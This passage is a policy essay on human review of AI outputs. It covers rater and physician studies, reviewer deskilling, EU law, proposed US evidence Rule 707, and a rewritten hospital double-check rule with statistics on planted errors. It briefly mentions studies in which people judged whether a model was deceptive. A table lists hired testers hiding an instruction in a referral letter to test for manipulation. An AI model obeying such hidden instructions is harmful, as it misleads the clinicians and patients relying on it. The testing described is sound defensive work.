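In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 raters judged such things as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. Panels of three raters were right on 62.5% of 3,957 items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. Always choosing correctly between the two would have given 78.0%. But when raters had help from the model, their accuracy on the items it got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. With a second kind of help, from Google's Gemini, the equivalent figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the raters also did better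 on items the models got right. The researchers did not assign the help at random, so other differences may have contributed. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions rather than by overruling wrong ones.

Reviewers may also have less to add as models improve. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared two groups of physicians with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 40 cases. Before the physicians had any help, the model was right on every case that most of either group got right. Only the model was right on another 13. A physician reviewing that model's answers would have had many more chances to change a correct diagnosis to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one.

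This fits a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). People working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together helped when the person was the stronger partner and hurt when the AI was. In a trial with GPT-4, physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

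The evidence is mixed for one natural remedy, asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

The best result in real care comes from a Swedish breast screening trial, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading of their scans or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and cut the reading work by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI support. The AI sent riskier scans to two radiologists and most others to one. The radiologists still read the scans themselves,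 which is very different from clicking to approve a finished report.

### Loss of skill

Someone who reviews a system's work for years may lose the ability to do that work. The best-known evidence comes from endoscopists in Poland who used software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. According to Sánchez, after the software came into routine use, their detection rate for adenomas (growths that can become cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in procedures done without it. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

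Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after use of similar software. Less experienced endoscopists found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. The figures for experienced endoscopists were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group seems to have lost skill, though the less experienced group's gain from before to after disappeared once the researchers accounted for which endoscopists did the procedures. But most of these endoscopists used the software for only about 100 to 300 procedures, and the results can't rule out a modest loss. A hospital that relies on reviewers would do well to have them occasionally work without the AI and to record the results.

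### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies that let governments use algorithms only if a person has some control over the final decision. The policies take three approaches, which *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) lists as restricting "solely" automated decisions, emphasising human discretion and requiring "meaningful" human input.

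Green's main objection is that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They rely on algorithms too much in some cases and too little in others, and are poor at judging when an algorithm is right. The policies may then make matters worse, because an agency can use the human reviewer to justify a flawed system and blame the reviewer when it fails. Green proposes instead that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

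Green's evidence may not apply to language models, because it came largely from simple risk scores, while a language model can explain its output. The radiologists did better with step-by-step explanations, but the dermatologists' trouble with convincing sources suggests that explanations won't always help.

A reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than none if the agency would use the system anyway. But Green argues that the promise of a reviewer is often what gets the system approved. If so, the fair comparison is between the reviewed system and whatever the agency did before, and the reviewed system might be worse.

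People also want a human involved for reasons that have little to do with error rates. Someone who has lost a benefit may want a person to hear them out and explain the decision. Green's evidence doesn't address that wish, but the wish supports a right to be heard, which an agency can offer without pretending that anyone checked the output. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, but treats this as a problem to solve through better design. The EDPS takes a similar view and adds that a human's presence should not serve to deflect accountability.

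### What European law requires

Two EU laws rely on human involvement in different ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 14 of the AI Act will apply from December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
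| What triggers it | A decision based "solely" on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects on someone | An AI system that the Act classes as high-risk |
| Who has the duty | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| What the human must be able to do | Where the law permits such decisions by contract or consent, step in when the individual asks and consider their objection | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system |
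| How nominal review could satisfy the wording | A person approves every output, so the decision is arguably no longer "solely" automated | The system has an override button that nobody uses |

Courts have made the GDPR's safeguards harder to escape. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts was little more than symbolic.

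The AI Act is more detailed. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness gives little protection. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch.

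A training certificate, a written policy and a log of signatures are easy to produce, but they show only that somebody set up a review. Better evidence would include what the reviewer could see, how many cases they handled in an hour, and what happened after they refused an output. The most important evidence would be how they performed when tested on outputs the organisation knew to be wrong, under a normal workload and with the current version of the system. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the Act wrongly assumes that oversight will be effective and should require such tests. Article 14 doesn't expressly require them, but a careful organisation could run them anyway.

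### A test for nominal review

Three measurements together can show whether a review is only nominal: the time per case, the override rate (how often reviewers refuse or change an output) and the share of deliberately inserted errors that reviewers catch. Each can mislead by itself. A long time per case may include a break. A low override rate may mean that nobody is checking or that the system is excellent. The same is true of a high concordance rate, the share of cases in which the system and the reviewer reach the same decision. If managers set a target for overrides, reviewers can meet it by refusing sound outputs.

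Airports have long tested screeners with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A clinic can similarly plant faulty prescription renewals, provided that its software blocks any that a physician approves. Staff should know that the clinic runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. The planted errors should resemble those in the AI system's failure profile, since reviewers who catch misspelt drug names may still miss a dose that is wrong for a patient with failing kidneys.

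Suppose physicians review 6,000 renewals a month from an AI system, and the clinic adds 50 with planted errors:

| Measurement | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | A careful check takes at least 40 seconds, but 4,800 of the 6,000 reviews took under 15 | At least 80% of the reviews were too quick to include the check |
| Override rate | Physicians refused 30 renewals (0.5%), while a panel that rechecked a random sample of the system's output estimates that 2%, or 120, were wrong | Even if every refusal was right, physicians caught at most 30 of the 120 (25%) |
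| Planted errors | Physicians caught 9 of 50 (18%) | They missed about four in five |
| The same 50 cases, given to similar physicians who decide before seeing the recommendation | They caught 40 (80%) | The physicians have the skill and the information to find most of these errors |

If physicians catch real errors as often as planted ones, the number that gets through each month is:

wrong renewals approved = renewals × error rate × (1 − share caught) = 6,000 × 0.02 × 0.82 ≈ 98

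With only 50 planted cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 83 to 108. The verdict doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the times alone show that most of these approvals are nominal.

The last row of the table helps the clinic choose a remedy. The physicians who decided first caught 80%, so more training probably wouldn't help, and the clinic should try giving reviewers more time or hiding the recommendation until they have decided. If those physicians had also caught only 18%, the clinic would need to look at their training or at what the screen shows them. Checking all 6,000 renewals at 40 seconds each would take about 67 hours a month. If the clinic can't spare those hours, it shouldn't tell patients that a physician checks every renewal.

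## Drafting a rule around the function performed

If a human reviewer does not close a gap, someone has to rewrite the rule, as lawmakers have done for an earlier technology. In the 1990s, many laws required contracts or customs documents to be written or signed, and it was unclear whether an electronic message could qualify. In 1996, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) published its Model Law on Electronic Commerce for countries to adapt. The Model Law identifies the purposes of writing and signatures and accepts any electronic method that serves them. Lawyers call this approach functional equivalence.

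Under the Model Law, an electronic message counts as writing if people can retrieve and use its contents later. A signature must identify someone and show that they approve of the document. The Model Law accepts any method that does both and is as reliable as the purpose requires. For example, a typed name might be enough to order a box of printer paper but not to sell a ship.

UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law recognised that paper can serve other functions too, such as making people stop and think before committing themselves. The Model Law's definition of writing omits this function, since a pencilled note also counts as writing and may involve very little thought. But the Model Law lets countries list exceptions. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, for example, does not apply to wills, where formalities help protect a frail person from greedy relatives. The method therefore depends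 on listing a safeguard's functions and deciding which ones to keep, because a drafter who misses one will accept a substitute that doesn't perform it.

### Proposed Rule 707, clause by clause

Rule 707 would apply this method to expert evidence in American federal courts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) thought it "critical" for a machine's output to meet the standards for human experts. National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) quotes the start of the version the committee published for comment, and Furman sets out the May 2026 redraft.

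| Clause | Text published in 2025 | Redraft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "Machine-generated evidence" | "A product of artificial intelligence" |
| Trigger | No expert witness presents the evidence, and it "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness" | The same |
| Reliability | Refers the reader to the four requirements in Rule 702(a) to (d) | Writes the four requirements out |
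| Expert | Does not require one | Ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but allows other proof in exceptional circumstances |
| Notice | Leaves it out of the text | Requires reasonable notice to the other side |
| Exemption | Output of "simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge may accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps |
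| Definition | None | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people |

Under the trigger, the judge considers whether a person giving the same evidence would have to qualify as an expert. If so, the machine's output must meet the standards that apply to an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, gave the committee an example. Police use a tool called Cellebrite to copy the contents of a phone, and a plain copy may need no expert. If they then feed the data into an AI tool that infers relationships between the phone's contacts, that tool is doing an analyst's work. The trigger distinguishes these two uses without naming either product.

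But imagining a person in the system's place also brings in the distinction courts draw between expert and lay witnesses. Under Rule 701, witnesses who are not experts can give opinions based on what they perceived, and courts often let someone who knows the defendant identify them in security footage. A prosecutor could argue that ordinary witnesses recognise faces too, so neither Rule 702 nor Rule 707 would apply. The better answer is that a program searching a database is more like a forensic examiner than someone who knows the defendant. The committee clearly has face matches in mind, but the wording leaves room for the prosecutor's argument. A drafter could rule it out by saying that the rule covers any conclusion a system draws about a disputed fact, whether or not a person would need expertise to draw it.

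Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that Roth, whose work on machine testimony the committee has drawn on, suggested similar wording, preferring "computer-generated conclusions" to "machine-generated evidence". The committee chose "artificial intelligence" instead. That term excludes faxes and emails, as the committee wanted, but it makes coverage depend partly on the type of technology. The breath-alcohol machine with 19,500 documented coding errors would probably fall outside the new definition, although its reading can convict someone. Lawyers could also spend days arguing over whether a DNA program that relies on conventional statistics is AI. "Computer-generated conclusions" would have covered the DNA program while still excluding faxes and emails.

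The four reliability requirements are easiest to follow with the face match described earlier, a score of 92 from a dark, grainy picture:

- The evidence must help the jury. A bare 92 hardly does, unless someone can explain how often a match with that score is wrong.
- It must rest on sufficient facts or data. The picture may be too poor, or the system may have learned from faces unlike the suspect's.
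- It must come from reliable principles and methods. Tests on passport photographs would show that the software can match faces under good conditions.
- It must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. The passport tests say little about a dark picture, so the evidence could easily fail here.

The party offering the match would have to show that it more likely than not meets all four, which is much harder than authenticating the printout.

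Rule 702 also opens with a fifth condition, that a witness be qualified by "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education". Neither version of Rule 707 includes it. A judge can infer something about a person's general competence from a degree, but software has no close equivalent. The official note to the redraft would have judges instead consider factors including whether independent bodies have evaluated the system and whether developers have validated it in similar circumstances. It also mentions which records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. This is a good use of functional equivalence because it replaces a credential with evidence about performance.

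The note is less consistent about systems that nobody can explain. It tells judges to exclude their output in most cases, as they might exclude a human expert who cannot say how experience led to a conclusion. But it also lets a party overcome the problem by having an expert show how the system learned and that its error rate is low. The second part is more useful. A clear explanation is good evidence that a person has a method, but a face-matching program can be accurate without explaining its results, and a language model can write a clear explanation for a wrong answer.

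### An expert for the judge, or for the jury?

The committee considered three versions of the expert clause in May. The first always required an expert to establish reliability. The second, which members preferred, ordinarily required one but let a judge rely on something else, such as convincing validation studies, in exceptional circumstances. The third also required an expert at the trial, so that the other side would have someone to cross-examine.

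Under the preferred version, an expert might satisfy the judge before the trial and never appear in front of the jury. Roth read "provide" to mean that a written statement could be enough, as it can be now in hearings about human experts. The judge would then test the basis for the evidence, but the jury would not see anyone challenge it. The note admits this concern and suggests that the other side could point to contradictions in the system's outputs or call its own expert, and that the judge could warn jurors not to assume that a machine is right.

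The third version would protect defendants better, particularly those who can't pay for an expert, but it would require a live witness even for a well-tested system whose accuracy nobody disputes. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, also thought that experts might become less necessary as the technology develops. One compromise would be to let a criminal defendant demand that the expert attend. The notice clause would make that workable, because the defence would know about the evidence in time to ask.

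### Objections to the rule

The committee received 59 written comments by its February deadline. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Many thought the 2025 text was far too broad. Above the Law pointed out that a calculator is a machine and that its numbers can be evidence. The exemption for simple scientific instruments was meant to cover such cases, but the text didn't define "simple". The trigger would already have excluded most uses of a calculator, since a witness needs no expertise to add up receipts. The objection was still fair, because lawyers should not have to interpret two clauses to be sure they can use a calculator.

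Critics also called the rule redundant. The law firm Becker, in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026), accepted that prompts and selective inputs can steer an AI system towards a preferred answer, but said courts can already handle these problems as questions of provenance, transparency and weight. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the Justice Department believed that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence. It does when an expert relies on the system, but Roth told the committee that a judge could now admit Cellebrite's analysis through a witness who isn't an expert, without any scrutiny under Rule 702. The department's representative argued that judges can already demand an expert under their general power to manage a trial, but a defendant couldn't be sure that the judge would use that power.

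The department also thought the rule was premature because it had not seen parties offer AI output without an expert. Owens said that federal defenders were already seeing it, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association agreed that it was time for a rule. The disagreement is factual, so the committee could investigate it. The committee has already had researchers survey federal judges about deepfakes (convincing fakes made with AI), and 15 of the 931 who replied had dealt with a challenge to one. A similar survey about AI output without an expert should include defence lawyers as well as judges, since a judge may not notice a problem that nobody raises.

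A more fundamental criticism is that the rule should not borrow from Rule 702 at all. In written testimony published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness objected to making readers translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into the world of algorithms, and wanted the committee to write standards for machines from scratch. Capra replied that experts often rely on AI, so separate standards would require a court to apply one set to the expert and another to the software behind the same opinion. The redraft is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the four general requirements and puts most of the advice about machines in the note. But a note is easier to overlook than a rule, and validation under similar conditions is important enough to go in the rule's text.

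The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) applauded the rule's aims but argued that the 2025 text would encourage unreliable evidence, because some lawyers might read a rule about evidence "without an expert" as permission to leave the expert out. Roth answered that the law already allows lawyers to do this. Both points have some merit, and the redraft's presumption in favour of an expert addresses much of the foundation's concern.

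### Where Rule 707 stands

The committee agreed unanimously in May to discuss the preferred redraft at an autumn conference with technical experts and lawyers. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), which represents companies and defence lawyers, asked for the conference to consider whether the rules were needed as well as how to word them.

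The committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an opening panel on deepfakes, with speakers from OpenAI, Meta, universities and the federal defenders. Deepfakes raise a different problem from the one Rule 707 addresses, because the party offering a deepfake presents it as a genuine recording. A separate draft, Rule 901(c), would first require the challenger to produce some evidence of fabrication. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

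The committee does not appear to have announced a decision on Rule 707 since. Legal Theory Blog reprints Bellin's view that the proposal "did not survive" public comment, and Law360 describes the project as close to being shelved, though the committee has not formally withdrawn the proposal. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that, even without further delay, the rule could not take effect for more than three years. The parent committee, which would have to approve any new draft for publication, next meets on 5 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

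Other courts may adopt rules first. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, and Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, expected the text in November. Meanwhile, a lawyer in an American federal court can use the note to the redraft as a checklist. The note isn't binding, but its questions about validation and error rates are worth asking any party that offers a machine's conclusion.

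### Deeming a process good enough

A drafter can also deem a system compliant if it follows a set process, instead of stating a function. Utah did this when it treated Doctronic's workflow as a proper clinical history. The EU's AI Act is more cautious, presuming that a high-risk system that conforms to an official European technical standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers.

Prescribing the steps a system must follow gives companies certainty, and an inspector can easily check whether the system followed them. This works well when the steps reliably produce the result. Pasteurising milk at a set temperature for a set time, for example, kills the bacteria whoever runs the dairy. Nobody knows of comparable steps that make a language model's answer correct.

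A hospital rule that counts a dose from approved software as a checked dose would formally close the coverage gap, but it would also remove the only check on the software's mistakes. If a drafter does need a deeming clause like this, it should lapse when the supplier changes the model, and evidence of bad results should be enough to override it. Utah's version would have been safer if the workflow had counted as a clinical history only while tests showed that it detected when patients left out something important.

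### Creating someone to hold responsible

Driverless cars posed a different problem, because traffic law punishes drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi that had made an illegal U-turn, but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, Californian police have been able to send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend the manufacturer's permit.

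The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by creating new legal roles before the cars are widely on the road. A company must apply to become the "authorised self-driving entity" for a vehicle and show that it is of good repute, financially sound and able to do the job. It is then responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. Someone at the controls becomes a "user-in-charge", who is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives while the system is on. They must still take over when the car properly signals them to, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance.

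The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". Regulators can enforce that standard by fining the company, ordering it to fix a problem, or suspending its authorisation. Concealing safety information can be a crime. The Act does not rely on penalty points, which suit a person who makes an occasional mistake and may drive more carefully with nine points on their licence. If 1,000 cars run the same software and all misread the same junction, ordering the company to fix the software would achieve more than issuing 1,000 tickets.

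Naming the responsible party in advance means an injured cyclist or a police officer doesn't have to work out who wrote which part of the software. This is harder to do in a hospital, where several companies may have contributed to one dosing tool. The hospital is the obvious choice, because it decides whether to use the tool and can switch it off. But it should be able to recover its losses from a supplier that hid a fault, or it will pay for mistakes it could not have found.

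Assigning responsibility for an error doesn't ensure that someone catches it. Police notify the manufacturer about the U-turn after the taxi has made it, but someone needs to find a wrong dose before it reaches the patient.

### Should the law treat people and AI alike?

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, argues in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020) that the law should generally not discriminate between people and AI doing the same thing. Abbott calls this legal neutrality. It rests on the concern that unequal rules push people towards the worse option, not on any claim that AI deserves rights. Employers pay payroll taxes on a clerk's wages but not on software, so a firm may replace a clerk with software that does the job worse. Accident law can instead favour people over AI. An injured pedestrian usually has to prove that a human driver was careless, while the maker of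 a defective product can be liable however careful it was. If a self-driving car is safer than a person, Abbott would judge it by the ordinary test of carelessness, so that the fear of lawsuits doesn't keep it off the road. Once such systems become common, people might have to meet the standard the systems set.

Checking whether a rule treats people and software alike is a good way to find hidden favouritism. A hospital that demands a 1% error rate from software but has never measured its nurses' error rate may be protecting its existing way of working rather than its patients. A drafter should also worry about exempting software from a rule if they would never exempt a new employee from it.

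A neutral rule that applies the same wording or test to people and AI can protect less well against AI errors. If every payment needs two approvers, the second approval is a weaker check when both approvers are copies of one model, because two copies often make the same mistake and two employees rarely do. Similarly, the same medical examination can reveal much more about a graduate than about a model.

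Bellin's remedy for AI evidence runs into this difficulty. Legal Theory Blog explains that Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI, then use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. This would stop the officer from repeating ChatGPT's opinion. But several of the exceptions rest on beliefs about people. For instance, courts admit what someone blurts out after a shock on the theory that they had no time to invent a lie. That reasoning doesn't apply to a model, which doesn't need such time to produce a false statement. The general exception for trustworthy statements would suit AI better, because a judge could ask for error rates before applying it. Bellin considers the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to the task, and it has the advantage of excluding AI statements unless a party can justify admitting them.

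Abbott's principle is easier to defend if it applies to the result and leaves open how to test for it. The UK's driving standard does roughly this by comparing the car with a careful human driver while using checks and penalties designed for a company that makes software. Abbott also presents neutrality as a default that lawmakers may depart from for good reasons, so different tests need not conflict with it.

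Some safeguards do more than prevent error, and these give a better reason to treat people and AI differently. The right to confront a witness also makes an accuser answer for the accusation in public. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle stand trial too, while a program never could, even if its sentences were more consistent.

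Not everyone would accept that argument. A defendant facing ten years in prison might well prefer a consistent program to a judge in a bad temper, and many people with worthy cases have waited years for a human decision. The argument also proves little about routine tasks, since few people care whether a human added up their tax bill. To test whether a safeguard serves dignity or legitimacy, a drafter can imagine a system that is always right. If the people it affects would still have a reasonable complaint, the drafter should keep a person in the role. A convicted defendant might complain that nobody had heard them. A patient who received the correct insulin dose would have little to complain about, so the drafter can rewrite the nurse's check around its function.

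### Rewriting the nurse's double check

The imaginary ward policy made a second nurse recalculate an insulin dose "when a nurse calculates" one. A function-based version could read:

1. **Purpose.** The check exists to find a wrong dose before the patient receives it.
2. **Trigger.** Except in an emergency, this rule applies to every dose of a listed drug and every change to its infusion rate, whoever or whatever works it out.
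3. **Check.** A checker must work out the dose, or a range of safe doses, from the order and the patient's record before seeing the first answer. The checker must consider the patient's age, weight, kidney function and latest results. Someone must then match the syringe or pump to the dose.
4. **Checker.** The checker may be a licensed nurse, pharmacist or prescriber, or a system that the hospital has approved. The checker must not rely on any source behind the first answer. A source is a person or system that chooses the inputs or the method. The hospital must test each kind of checker on the errors that the first source is known to make.
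5. **Automatic changes.** If a system adjusts an infusion by itself, the checker may set upper and lower limits in advance, for no more than four hours at a time.
6. **Disagreement.** If the answers differ by more than the margin set for the drug, or the dose falls outside the safe range, nobody may give it until a prescriber or pharmacist has decided what to do.
7. **Responsibility.** The hospital answers for the check and names a person on duty who can stop each system. The record must show both answers and their sources, including the version of any software.
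8. **Breach.** A nurse who gives an unchecked dose must report it by the end of the shift. If a system gives one, the hospital must stop using it for that drug until it has found and fixed the cause.

Clause 3 uses a range because nobody at the bedside can rerun a model with a dozen inputs. A nurse can, however, use the ward's protocol to work out that a particular patient should receive between 4 and 8 units. If the program recommends 14, the nurse stops the dose. Errors within the range still get through, such as a recommendation of 8 units when the right dose is 5. A hospital can narrow the range for fragile patients, but this will cause more false alarms.

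Clause 4 applies the testing duty to people as well as software. This is a neutral rule in Abbott's sense, and it is needed because the nurses checked independently in only 1% of administrations. The hospital can test whether the check works as staff ordinarily carry it out, without examining every nurse separately.

Running four cases through the draft shows where it helps and where errors can still get through:

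| Case | Old wording | New rule | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse works out the dose without AI | A second nurse recalculates it | A colleague or an approved system works it out separately | The patient's record gives the wrong weight, and both answers rely on it |
| A nurse asks a language model for the dose | A second nurse must check, but may ask the same model | The model is a source, so the checker may not use it | The first nurse doesn't record using it, or the checker uses another model with the same blind spot |
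| An AI system sets the infusion rate alone | Nobody has a duty to check | A checker sets limits, and a named person can stop the system | The rate is wrong but stays within the limits |
| A nurse multiplies weight by dose on a pocket calculator | A second nurse recalculates | The calculator is not a source, so both nurses may use it | Both nurses choose the wrong formula |

The pocket calculator is in the list because simpler wording would wrongly exclude it. If clause 4 had said that the two answers must not come from the same device or software, two nurses could not share a calculator, though banning this would protect nobody. Rule 707's first draft had a similar problem. The definition of a source avoids it by focusing on what the device determines. A calculator only multiplies the numbers the nurse enters. A phone app that takes the patient's weight and applies its own formula determines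 the method, so it counts as a source even if it contains no AI.

The new rule would help a nurse who works alone at night. Manitoba's standard has a lone practitioner do both checks, but people easily repeat their own mistakes. Clause 4 would let an approved system provide the second answer. The label-reading camera could also do the matching in clause 3, once the hospital knew how often the camera misread labels.

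The system that works alone needed its own clause. If it adjusts an infusion every five minutes, it makes 288 decisions a day for one patient and 5,760 on a ward of 20. No nurse could check each one, and a rule that required it would produce thousands of reviews in name only. Under clause 5, a checker sets limits at least six times a day for each patient, or 120 times for the ward. That is still a lot of work, so a hospital would probably give most of it to a second system and have a nurse or pharmacist handle cases where the two systems disagree.

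Nurses' use of language models is the hardest case to police, because nurses can consult a chatbot on their own phones, and one who expects a reprimand will not write it in the record. The hospital would do better to offer an approved tool that automatically records each use. Even then, a checker who uses a different company's model may get the same wrong answer, which is one reason for the testing duty in clause 4.

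The rule takes more work than a second signature, and staff would soon ignore it if a hospital applied it to every drug. ISMP's advice to keep double checks for a few tasks also applies to the new version. A hospital could start with intravenous insulin and one or two other drugs, and drop any check that its tests show to be useless.

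## Setting checks and sample sizes to match the failures

The rewritten ward rule requires the hospital to test each kind of checker but doesn't specify how or on how many cases. The hospital can use the failure profile to help decide both. The rarer an error is, the more cases someone has to examine before finding no errors is meaningful evidence.

### A check for each kind of failure

| Failure | Check | Example | What can still get through |
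|---|---|---|---|
| Confident fabrication | Source verification | An auditor opens each contract clause that a memo cites | Relevant clauses that the model never mentioned |
| Omission | Comparison with the full source | A physician listens to some recorded visits and lists what the AI scribe left out | Anything that nobody said aloud |
| Sensitivity to wording | Repeated queries | A pharmacy asks for the same dose in several wordings and holds the case if the answers differ | A mistake the model makes every time |
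| Shared faults | A differently built checker | A nurse works out a safe range from a printed protocol | Errors in the patient's record, which both checkers use |
| Change after an update | A fixed test set, run again | A clinic compares the old and new versions case by case | Failures on kinds of case that the set lacks |
| Rare severe error | Targeted review | A physician reads every blood-thinner renewal for patients over 75 | Severe errors in patients nobody thought to target |
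| Deliberate manipulation | Attacks by hired testers | A tester hides an instruction in a referral letter | Tricks that the testers didn't think of |

Software can look up every title to check that the source exists, but someone still has to read the source to see whether it supports the claim.

Repeating a query to catch errors often takes more runs than one might expect. Suppose a model gives the same wrong dose in one run out of five and the right dose in the others. If the runs are independent, three runs will produce both answers only 48% of the time, while ten will do so 89% of the time. Running the query ten times is reasonable for an insulin dose.

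### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of errors, and their misses have a correlation of *r*. Then:

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the share they would both miss by coincidence. The second is the extra share they miss because they tend to fail on the same cases. If each checker misses 5% of errors, the results are:

| Correlation (r) | Share that both miss | Errors that get through, out of 10,000 |
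|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 25 |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 0.4 | 2.15% | 215 |
| 0.6 | 3.1% | 310 |
| 1 | 5% | 500 |

A hospital that assumed the two checkers err independently would expect 25 errors to get through. With a correlation of 0.6, 310 would get through, because the second checker would miss 62% of the errors that got past the first. Even a correlation of 0.4, close to what researchers have measured between leading models, would let through more than eight times as many errors as expected.

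So a less accurate second checker can be the better choice if its misses are independent of the first checker's. If the first misses 5% of errors and the second independently misses 20%, both miss only 1%. Two checkers that each miss 5%, with a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, both miss about 3%.

The hospital can measure the overlap by planting errors. Suppose it gives the same 400 faulty doses to both checkers separately, and each misses 20, including 12 that both miss. The shared misses are then 3% of the doses, and the correlation between the checkers' misses is about 0.58. With only 12 shared misses, the true share could plausibly be from 1.6% to 5.2%, but that range is narrow enough to reject the 0.25% expected if the misses were independent.

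### What a clean sample can rule out

Finding no failures in a sample doesn't show that there are none. The standard calculation looks for the highest true failure rate, *f*, that would still produce a clean sample of *n* independent cases 5% of the time:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this upper limit a bound at 95% confidence. A related calculation gives the chance that a rare fault turns up in the sample at all:

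| Cases reviewed | Highest failure rate still plausible if all are clean | Chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 case in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 12% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 39% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 95% |

Finding no errors in 250 cases could not rule out a failure rate of 1.2%, which would mean 120 wrong renewals a month in a programme that issues 10,000.

The figures also hold only if the reviewer notices every failure. If physicians catch only 18% of errors, as in the earlier clinic example, the failure rate could still be almost 7% after 250 apparently clean cases.

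Rules often set the sample size as a percentage of cases, but how much a sample can reveal depends mainly on the number of cases in it. A 5% sample of 10,000 renewals contains a useful 500 cases, but a 5% sample of 400 contains only 20, and finding no failures in 20 cases doesn't rule out a failure rate of 14%. A small programme needs to review a much larger share of its cases, so it would make sense to require "5% or 300 cases, whichever is more", or every case if there are fewer than 300.

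A fault that affects 1 renewal in 2,000 would occur about five times a month in the larger programme. A random monthly sample of 500 renewals has a 22% chance of including at least one faulty renewal, and it would take a year of these samples to reach a 95% chance. By then about 60 patients would have received a faulty renewal.

Targeted review can do much better with the same effort. Suppose all five faults occur among patients over 75 on blood thinners, who account for 500 of the 10,000 renewals. Physicians who read only those 500 would see all five faults in the first month. But they would see none of the other 9,500 renewals, so some of the renewals they read must still be chosen at random in case the danger is elsewhere.

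### Utah's three phases

Utah's plan for Doctronic's prescription renewals reduces physician review in steps. Under the agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and each quarter the company analyses the cases its system passed to a physician.

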